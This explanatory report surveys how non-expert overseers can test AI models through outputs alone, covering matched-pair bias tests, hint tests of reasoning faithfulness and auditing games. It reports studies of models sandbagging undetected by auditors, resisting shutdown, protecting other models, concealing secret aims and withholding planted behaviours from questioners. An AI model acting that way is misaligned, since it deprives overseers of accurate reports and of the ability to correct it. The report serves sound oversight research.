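# What non-expert overseers can learn about an AI model from black-box behavioural testing

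## What a non-expert can see of a model

The AI models behind chatbots and similar products get their behaviour from training on large amounts of data. No programmer specifies what a model will do in each case, and its developers cannot yet reliably work this out by examining the finished model. People who decide whether a model is fit for use therefore test it by giving it inputs, studying the outputs and inferring how it will behave later. Many of them are non-expert overseers, people responsible for judging or approving an AI system who have no training in AI research.

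What a non-expert sees of a model depends on their job. A regulator who receives a company's report before a model's release reads about tests that others chose and ran, and may never use the model. The testing behind the report can be brief. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. A hospital board that has to approve a chatbot for patients sees the vendor's demonstration and a page of scores, and may run a trial in which nurses type in questions that patients ask. A journalist can ask a public model almost any question, but only through the finished product, whose safety filters can hide what the underlying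 model is able to do.

### Kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took some of their terms for access from software testing and added others. The main terms have an everyday parallel in buying a used car.

Black-box access means being able to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and nothing else. It is like test-driving a car without opening the bonnet. White-box access means being able to inspect or alter the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input), much as a mechanic can take an engine apart. Outside-the-box access means having information about how a model was trained, tested and deployed, like a car's service history. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous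 audit.

Overseers often have an intermediate level of access. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a company may let evaluators read that text unedited. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access because the reasoning is another output, but it can help a tester tell a refusal from a real inability. A tester may also be able to set the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's conversation. Reading the prompt a vendor has already written counts instead as information about deployment. If the hospital's chatbot will not discuss doses, the vendor's prompt may show that an instruction forbids it, which a tester could not establish by asking the chatbot about doses.

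Grey-box access goes beyond black-box access by giving testers a limited view of the model's internals. For example, testers may see the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word, which show how close it came to a different answer without the same question having to be asked repeatedly. Researchers draw the boundaries of grey-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box when evaluators can supply only their own training examples. An overseer who reads "grey-box access" in a report therefore has to check what the evaluators could actually do.

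### Ability, tendency and reason

Behavioural tests can address what a model can do, what it tends to do and why, but they do not answer these questions equally well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. A model may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon but refuse to give the explanation.

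A single clear success on a test of ability shows that the model can do the task, provided luck cannot explain the result. A failure shows less, because the tester may have asked badly or the model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability when tested.

Tendency is harder, because it concerns how often something happens across situations, and the tester sees only a sample. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but leans towards one sex or age group when it hands out responsibilities. Its skill does nothing to remove the leaning. They also show that the two call for different mathematics. In the standard model of ability, the chance of success on a test item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the item's difficulty, a the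 steepness of the curve and σ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. With a tendency such as caution, both too little and too much can spoil the result, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the range that the item tolerates. Their example is a system that likes red and has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red produces the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the same preference doesn't change the choice. A test therefore reveals a tendency only where it can change the outcome, and an overseer who tries only easy cases will tend to see a sound system.

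A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how it tends to behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found the two largely unrelated. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answer to a short description of a dilemma need not match what it does as an agent with tools, files and a long stream of incoming messages. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can widen the difference between its behaviour in tests and in use.

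Outputs are least useful for settling why a model acted as it did. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. The behaviour changed with the wording of the instruction to allow shutdown and its place in the prompt. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the written reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a similar set-up. They concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be the main goal, rather than protecting itself, as a reader of the trials might well conclude. The resistance vanished once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority. The question remains open, however, because researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw models act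 to keep other models running under prompts that did not stress the task's importance, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act on aims or habits that its developers or users did not intend. The model's abilities determine only how much harm this tendency can do. The reasons for a behaviour matter because they determine where it will turn up next. For example, if a model resists shutdown because of a muddled instruction, a clearer one will solve the problem. But if the cause is something more like self-preservation, the clearer instruction may change the model's behaviour in that one test without removing the cause. We can study these tendencies without deciding whether a model really wants anything. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its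 behaviour.

### Planting a fault to see who finds it

When a tester finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, usually nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the tester missed something. Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games, in which one team plants faults in models and another team tries to find the faults without knowing which models have them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were sound, though two of them had odd habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching languages mid-reasoning. The other team consisted of three or four specialists with 160 person-hours for the first phase. They relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying out prompts. They could also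 measure activations but put little trust in the results. They judged one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three sound models and cleared one of the sandbagging models, naming it as the only one fit to deploy.

A miss is passing a faulty model as sound, and a false alarm is flagging a sound model as faulty. The specialists missed one of the two faulty models and flagged all three sound ones, so they got one of the five right. Passing all five without looking would have got three right, and flagging all five would have got two. A detection figure therefore means little unless both kinds of error are reported.

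False alarms matter more as faults get rarer. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 chatbot answers, ten of which contain a hidden sales pitch. The reviewer catches nine of the ten but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless answers. Of the roughly 59 answers flagged, only nine contain a sales pitch. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) found this problem when they tested automatic classifiers and AI judges, though not human reviewers, on ten kinds of covert influence. Unless the false-alarm rate was tiny, the detectors either overwhelmed auditors with false alarms or missed rare manipulations.

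Human teams are scarce, and they cannot replay a game once they know the answer. Researchers therefore also use an investigator agent, an AI model set to test another model and report what is wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of models to test among the studies here. The team planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving only praise to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gives 56 models.

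The training against confession matters because the target is a hidden behaviour, an unwanted behaviour that a model does not admit to when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts without this training, and on about 2 per cent after the stronger of the two methods. The investigator agent starts with roughly the access a person has at a chat window. It can set a system prompt and carry on a conversation. It then submits up to ten guesses, and another AI model checks whether any matches the planted behaviour.

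Deliberately planted faults stand in for faults that arise naturally in training, and they may be easier or harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make their models easier to audit than one whose faults arose diffusely. Taylor and colleagues worry that a team that sets out to deceive may produce faults that are harder to detect than those that arise by accident.

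### Whose performance the studies measured

The main limit of this evidence is that few studies use lay people as overseers. The overseers are mostly specialists or AI agents.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, come closest to the overseer's situation. They gave 71 university students, most with no experience of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave badly to find its faults), 12 minutes to find failures in a shopping assistant, and another 12 minutes with AI help. The students exposed a failure in 11 of 248 attempts without help and 51 of 310 with it. Thirty-five of the 71 found nothing under either condition. The faults were real, which makes the task lifelike, but nobody had a full list of them, so the number the students missed is unknown. Some of the students were also studying computer science or AI, so the group is not representative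 of overseers such as hospital board members.

In a much larger experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) planted a fault in a chatbot but did not ask the lay participants to audit it. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search page or a chatbot. When the chatbot was instructed to push certain titles, 22.3 per cent of its users reported noticing any bias. This fell to 14.6 per cent when it was also instructed to hide its purpose. These participants were there to choose a book, so an overseer looking for trouble should do better, but how much better is uncertain. In a further group, the researchers warned participants beforehand and labelled the sponsored books, but accuracy in naming the promoted titles still averaged only 35.1 per cent, counting those who reported no bias as zero.

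Some smaller findings suggest that lay people can catch obvious manipulation and contradictions. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), users readily flagged open product plugs and a chatbot that cited its own licence number, but often missed manipulation that looked like ordinary help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), many of the online participants who correctly judged a model's claims did so by catching it in contradictions. This method would probably fail against a model that deceives competently.

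In older experiments, known as sandwiching, people who lack some skill supervise a model on a task that experts can check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports that talking with the model helped such people a surprising amount, though imperfectly, on two sets of hard questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure in these experiments as the gap between results under non-expert and expert supervision. The experiments test whether non-experts can get good work out of a model, not whether they can find a fault that it conceals.

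For most questions, an overseer has to infer what lay people could find from what experts have found. Experts' failures are a safer basis for this than their successes. When specialists with more time, more access and better tools fail to find a fault, a board with only a chat window and an afternoon will very probably miss the same kind of fault, provided the search depends on technical skill. The sandbagging game shows that a determined team can hide a fault from experts, but other faults may be easier to find.

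Success carries over less easily from investigator agents to human overseers. Sheshadri and colleagues recount an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective, but those teams had auditing tools that a buyer or a judge may lack. An agent's success through chat alone shows that chat can reveal the evidence, but a person might not think of the right question or recognise the answer. The agent also has ten guesses and a checker that knows the solution, neither of which an overseer has.

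The inference from expert failure has one exception. Some faults are visible mainly to people who know the setting, and lay people can be better than specialists at finding them. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 45 users examined an image generator over three weeks, cites earlier work in which people with disabilities identified stereotypes in generated pictures, which showed disabled people mostly in wheelchairs, and as sad and incapable. A nurse on the hospital's review panel might likewise notice that a chatbot's technically correct advice is no use to someone who lives alone and cannot get to a pharmacy.

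## Changing the input and comparing the answers

A perturbation test changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes when it should not, or fails to change when it should. It needs only black-box access and depends more on careful writing and counting than on technical skill.

The method is older than today's AI models. To measure discrimination in hiring, researchers write equally good applications that differ in a signal such as the applicant's name, and compare how employers respond. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes this method, the correspondence audit, as the gold standard for showing that discrimination caused a decision, because the comparison is built into the design. It also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to write dozens of matched applications for each kind of job, and do so again whenever a developer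 retrains the model.

### Writing and running the pairs

The overseer first writes down what should and should not affect the answer. Suppose the hospital board's chatbot tells patients either to come in today or to wait. Its advice should depend on how severe the symptoms are, but not on whether the patient has private or public insurance. The board should decide this before it sees any answers, because people can find a medical excuse for almost any difference in the advice once they know about it.

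Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, audited how five models rate the urgency of emergency patients. They decided in advance to count a model as sensitive to gender if swapping the patient's gender changed more than 5 per cent of its ratings. They excluded 22 cases from the comparison because the patient's condition was linked to sex.

The next step is to write pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) is a good example to follow, with 24,024 pairs of job candidates who match in education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in name. To test the chatbot, the board could take real patient questions, add a mention of private insurance, and write a second version that changes only the word "private" to "public". A second set of pairs can test whether the chatbot fails to change its advice when it should. One version in each pair includes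 a detail that should change the advice, such as chest pain spreading to the left arm, and the board counts the pairs in which the advice stays the same.

The overseer then sends each version several times, always in a new conversation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Five runs of each version are enough to show which answers are stable, and the overseer can treat the most common of the five as the model's answer. Young and Matthews measured this ordinary variation by repeating identical inputs, and found that about 0.4 per cent of ratings changed. When they swapped the patient's gender, one model, Gemini-3-Flash, changed 11.7 per cent of its ratings. Ordinary variation differs between models, so the overseer needs to measure it for each one.

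Ordinary variation in a model's answers also helps to show which cases are sensitive to a changed input. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how hiring judgements change when AI-written summaries of the same résumé carry different names. Changing the name had an unusually large effect in some of its 57,808 matched groups, mostly those where the model's judgements were already unstable. Of the groups with these large effects, between 72 and 88 per cent also varied unusually widely when the name stayed the same and only the random element differed, compared with about 20 per cent if the two kinds of variation had been unrelated.

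Repeated runs of a question don't count as extra pairs. They show more accurately how the model answers that question, but testing whether the effect holds more widely requires new questions.

### Counting the changes

Suppose the board runs 200 pairs. In 164 of them the advice is the same for both kinds of insurance. In 27 pairs the chatbot tells the privately insured patient to come in today and the publicly insured patient to wait. In the other 9 it does the reverse. These figures are invented too.

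If insurance made no difference, the 36 changed pairs should split about evenly, like tossed coins. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the split is from even. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(27 − 9)² / (27 + 9) = 324 / 36 = 9

Chance alone would produce a value of 9 or more only about three times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.003). This calculation doesn't use the 164 unchanged pairs, but the effect size does: the difference was 18 pairs in 200, or 9 percentage points, in favour of the privately insured patients.

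Two hundred pairs with five runs of each version make 2,000 messages, so somebody would have to automate the sending. A panel typing by hand might manage 40 pairs. At the same rates, about five pairs would flip one way and two the other. Seven coin tosses give a split at least that uneven 45 per cent of the time, so the panel would learn very little.

The number of changes and their direction reveal different faults. In the study by Young and Matthews, Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8 per cent of 9,346 pairs, the highest rate of the five models, but the changes went against men only slightly more often than against women. DeepSeek-V3.1 was clearly slanted against women, rating the woman as less urgent than the otherwise identical man 2.15 times as often as the reverse. Comparing group averages could easily have missed this, because DeepSeek's ratings matched actual hospital admissions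 almost equally well for women and men.

Overseers should count changed answers in both directions, even when they expect changes in only one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied McNemar's test to decisions by seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, the gender and race effects that the models' reasoning mostly left out all favoured women and Black candidates. A reviewer who looked only for discrimination against these groups would have missed those effects.

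An overseer who tests more features will get more false alarms by chance. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one in twenty features that have no effect will appear to matter. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of features they test. If insurance had been one of twenty features in the chatbot test, the threshold would have been 0.0025, and the invented result (0.0027 before rounding) would have been slightly too high to count as significant.

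Because only the insurance differed within each pair, a clear result shows that insurance affects the advice, but not why. The model may have learned from texts in which privately insured patients are seen sooner. It may treat public insurance as a sign of something else, such as age. Or the vendor's system prompt may contain an instruction to bring in private patients.

Young and Matthews found that Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 both tended to rate women as less urgent, but the causes differed. When the researchers changed the stated gender but not the name, Gemini's bias disappeared, while DeepSeek still disfavoured women 1.57 times as often as it disfavoured men. The original pairs changed name and gender together, so they could not have distinguished the two causes.

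The count also doesn't show whether the effect is wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, and leave the question of whether the shift is improper for the task to a later review.

### Predicting the next answer

An overseer who has studied a model's answers can check their understanding by testing simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's answers to new inputs. The overseer writes down predictions for a new set of questions, sends the questions to the model and counts the correct predictions. They need a score to compare this with, such as their own score before studying the model. If the score has not risen, the overseer has not learned anything that helps with new cases.

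Researchers have mostly used this test to find out whether a model's explanations of its own answers help people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran it with 28 student volunteers. Of these, 22 used language models regularly or often, which sets them apart from typical lay people, but only two had in-depth knowledge of research on explaining AI.

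The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version, whether or not they thought it would be right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they did both again with GPT-4's explanation in view. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no and explained that the two objects differ in purpose, shape and weight. The altered question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified the Oscars to the standard size, shape and weight.

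Each of the 50 original questions had seven alterations. Three AI models wrote one alteration each. The other four alterations followed fixed rules: reversing an assumption (as in the Oscars example), adding background facts, replacing a key term with a related one, and changing a word of degree, such as "all" to "some".

| Kind of altered question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change in points |
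|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Word of degree changed | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall, as reported | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2 |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. With the explanations, the volunteers' overall accuracy rose by two points, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

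Even the small rise in accuracy may be chance. Each kind of question received 100 judgements, so a two-point gain means two more correct predictions. Participants answered the same questions again with explanations added, and this paired design can detect smaller effects than a comparison between separate groups, where the margin of error on each difference would be between 10 and 14 points. The result of a paired comparison depends on how many predictions went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Hong and Roth report only the net change, but we can still work out the best case for the explanations.

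A two-point gain on 100 judgements cannot be told from chance. Even in the best case, where two predictions improved and none got worse, the result is as likely as two coin tosses landing the same way, which happens half the time. The best case for a four-point gain would still arise by chance one time in eight. The six-point gain for added background facts could pass the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.03), but only if six predictions improved and none got worse. With seven better and one worse, p rises to 0.07. Testing seven kinds of question also lowers the threshold for each to about 0.007.

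Combining the kinds gives 700 judgements and a net gain of about 14 correct predictions. This gain would be significant under McNemar's test only if no more than about 50 predictions in total had switched from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Hong and Roth report neither the number of switches nor a significance test. The judgements are also not independent, because they came from only 28 people and 50 original questions. The explanation always came second, so part of the rise in accuracy and confidence may come from seeing the question again.

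Hong and Roth read their results more favourably. They conclude that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour, though they call the improvement modest and uneven and acknowledge that their small sample makes small effects hard to detect. They also cite the volunteers' written reasons, in which some volunteers found a rule in the explanation and applied it correctly to the new question, while others were misled by a plausible detail. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and thought it settled how GPT-4 would answer about police officers.

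Their other evidence comes from AI judges, which made the same kind of prediction. With explanations, the weaker judge gained about 30 points on average and the stronger one about 15. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one typical condition, explanations raised the stronger judge's overall accuracy from 49 to 69 per cent. The share of questions it attempted rose from 59 to 80 per cent, while its accuracy on those rose only from 83 to 87 per cent. Most of the gain came from attempting more questions, so it is weak evidence of how much people would learn.

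Earlier studies with people also give little reason to expect large gains. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) trained 32 undergraduates, all with some background in computing or statistics, to predict the outputs of small models that classified film reviews or estimated people's incomes. They tested five ways of explaining the models and collected 2,166 responses. Two of the twenty comparisons in their two main analyses showed a clear improvement, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were mostly 8 to 13 points, so the study could have missed useful effects. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it had helped them.

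In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the test to chatbots' written explanations. They asked crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying exam to infer from an explanation by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 how the model would answer related yes-or-no questions. The crowdworkers were right about 80 per cent of the time. This figure is not comparable with Hong and Roth's 63 per cent, because Chen and colleagues counted only questions that the explanation seemed to settle, and they did not test how well people could predict the answers without an explanation.

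One example from the study shows how a sensible explanation can mislead. GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same of pork belly, but it said that would not be hard to find. Across the study, how plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with how well it predicted the model's answers.

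The kind of explanation may matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), the Vienna researchers Hong and Roth compared several kinds, using GPT-5-mini instead of people to make the predictions. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the rate of exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. Quoting the sentence that most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, and listing single influential words added almost nothing.

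Much of the benefit came from information about the task rather than the model. One model's reasoning still helped GPT-5-mini predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers and about 18 when it predicted the other models' answers. An overseer who reads such reasoning may therefore learn mainly about the subject of the question and mistake this for knowledge of the model.

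The strongest evidence in favour of explanations also uses AI predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of related cases from fields such as health, business and ethics. Explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points. To allow for how hard each set was to predict, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

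(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

On this scale, their models' explanations scored between 11 and 37 per cent. The same formula gives about 5 per cent for Hong and Roth's volunteers, though on different questions and with an older model. A model's own explanations also worked slightly better than other models' explanations of the same answer, which suggests that its own explanations contain some information about the model.

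But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five AI predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An overseer who read only the first answer would have thought the model followed a principle it didn't follow.

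### Slipping in a hint

The swapped-sexes case shows that a model's stated reasons can leave out something that changed its answer. Researchers call stated reasons faithful when they reflect what led to the answer. In a hint test, the tester adds a cue to a question and checks whether the model's answer changes to the one the cue suggests. If it does, the tester checks whether the model's stated reasons mention the cue.

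*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. Young then added hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and an AI judge read the reasoning in each.

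By this judge's count, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. The models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, the professor 53.9 per cent and their own supposed earlier choice only 35.5 per cent. The low rates matter more to most overseers, because social pressure like that in the last two hints is common in ordinary conversation.

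By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An overseer using a product that hides the reasoning would therefore miss most of these admissions.

The results depend heavily on what counts as mentioning a hint. A second method, which looked for key phrases before consulting AI judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7, and a rate for the professor hint of 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. A vendor that reports a high rate should have to say how it decided that a model had acknowledged a hint.

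For the same reason, the available results do not show whether models are becoming more open about their reasons. Young took the procedure from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and he attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

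*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a subtler cue, a black square that marked the right option in sample questions and then a possibly wrong option in the real question. Three reasoning models mentioned the square between 17 and 35 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the best of the non-reasoning models.

A model may also fail to report an influence that appears in its own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, such as a decision to avoid naming Lincoln, and the answers changed accordingly. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted thought 35.3 per cent of the time when it was plausible and 5.1 per cent when it was extreme. This test requires editing the model's reasoning, which a user of an ordinary chat window cannot do.

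Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests work only while models can be swayed by crude hints. As models improve, they follow fewer hints, so the test has less to measure. The models Young tested still followed the hints between 20 and 45 per cent of the time on average, but all of them were open-weight. If a stronger model ignores every hint, the test has not shown that the model's stated reasons are complete.

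An overseer can avoid part of this problem by using features that matter in the real task, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with their matched pairs. In one loan application they changed a single sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision. It said in the rejection that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and in the approval that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of its responses.

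The hospital board could do something similar by asking about chest pain with and without a line saying that the patient's sister thinks it is only heartburn. It should send both versions several times, since a single changed answer may be ordinary variation. If the advice regularly becomes less urgent when the line is included and the chatbot never mentions the sister, its stated reasons are incomplete. They may still be incomplete even if it does mention her. The board should also collect some answers without asking for reasons, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that requesting an explanation can make a model's answers worse.

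### How perturbation tests mislead

A pair may differ in more ways than its author intended. A change of name can suggest a different sex, ethnic group, age or social class, and the model may respond to any of them. Results can also depend on how a feature is signalled. Arcuschin and colleagues tested gender by changing pronouns, changing first names and adding words such as "male", and a model could show an effect with one method and none with another. They used an AI judge to remove features whose pairs introduced other differences. A small panel can instead ask a colleague who does not know the purpose of the test to list every difference between the two versions.

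Altered inputs can also be unlike anything a real user would write. Hase and Bansal acknowledge this problem in their film reviews. One program turned "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" into "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Overseers may learn little from a model's response to such a sentence about how it responds to real reviews. Odd wording may also make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested. Mayne and colleagues saw occasional signs of evaluation awareness despite taking care to use realistic cases.

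Their solution was to choose pairs of existing records that differed in no more than two features. They argue that changing one feature at a time misses effects that appear only in combination. For instance, a chatbot might treat patients fairly when only their age or only their insurance changes, but give worse advice to older patients with public insurance. However, when two features change together, the overseer can't tell which one made the difference. It makes sense to use single changes to identify a cause, then add realistic combinations to see whether the finding holds.

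The hardest problem is a trigger that nobody thought to vary. The model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to give only praise to Anthropic's researchers would pass any number of paired tests that varied only insurance, age or sex. Even when testers vary the right feature, they may need a large sample if it rarely has an effect. Arcuschin and colleagues relied less on human guesses by having an AI model read 30 inputs for each task and propose features to test. They found effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing that earlier manual studies had not covered. But the AI model could propose only features that seemed relevant from those inputs. Nurses and patients can suggest other features, such as whether the person asking has a car or is writing on behalf of a parent.

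## Questioning the model to find hidden behaviour

An overseer who does not know which feature to vary can question the model more freely, look for anything odd in its answers, and then check it with matched pairs. This takes only a chat window, but some of the most effective methods need more access.

### What to try in a chat window

The simplest method is to ask the model whether it has hidden aims or habits. A detailed admission is worth following up, but a denial shows very little. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 secret aims alongside ordinary tasks and told it to keep the aims confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective when asked directly, whereas Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 revealed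 up to 40 per cent of the details of its secret aims. An overseer rarely knows how candid a given model is, and so cannot tell how much weight to give its denial.

The overseer can also pose as different people and ask about different subjects. Several of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted in the AuditBench models appear only with certain people or subjects. Some models invent citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, and others become sceptical of AI regulation when the conversation turns to a specific law. The hospital board's testers could write as a patient, a worried relative, a nurse or a drug company's representative, and ask about bills, complaints and rival hospitals as well as symptoms.

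Some behaviours appear only as a conversation goes on. One of the planted behaviours is a tone that becomes drastically more enthusiastic over time, and another is a growing defensiveness about the dignity of inanimate objects. This also happens in models without planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Google's Gemma 3 that produces what looks like emotional distress, but only after several exchanges, so a panel that asks one question per conversation would never see it.

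An overseer will soon run out of new questions, but can ask a second AI model to write a hundred varied openings, then send each one in a new conversation. Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour that automated techniques found in open-weight models, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. According to Transluce, such behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved, and often appear only after widespread use.

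The second model can also use the answers to improve its questions. In *BLOOM-WILT*, an AI auditor revises its approach between rounds, using scores from its earlier conversations. It did better than a standard AI auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and changed the models' safety ranking. The method also makes the tested model more likely to use certain words in its answer, which a chat user cannot do, so the revised questions may account for only part of the gain. An overseer can still revise questions by hand, by picking out the oddest answers in each batch and asking the second model for more questions like the ones that produced them.

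### What an AI investigator found by questioning

AuditBench provides the fullest measurements of how often questioning finds a hidden behaviour, but the questioner was an AI agent, not a person. The main experiment tested 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It examined each version 16 times using only ordinary chat, and another 16 times with each of twelve additional tools, which makes 896 runs for each of the 13 set-ups. In each run the agent wrote about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before making ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

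With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Three of the additional tools change the form of the exchange. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. User sampling makes the model write the message that a user might send. In text completion, the model continues text outside any conversation. These tools did not help when the agent wrote its own inputs for them, but they helped a great deal when a second model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent received all the results.

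| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs | Offered by a public chat product? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | Mostly |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with inputs by the agent | 34.5–35.0% | No |
| Prefilling, with inputs by a second model | 51.6% | No |
| User sampling, with inputs by a second model | 53.2% | No |
| Text completion, with inputs by a second model | 58.0% | No |

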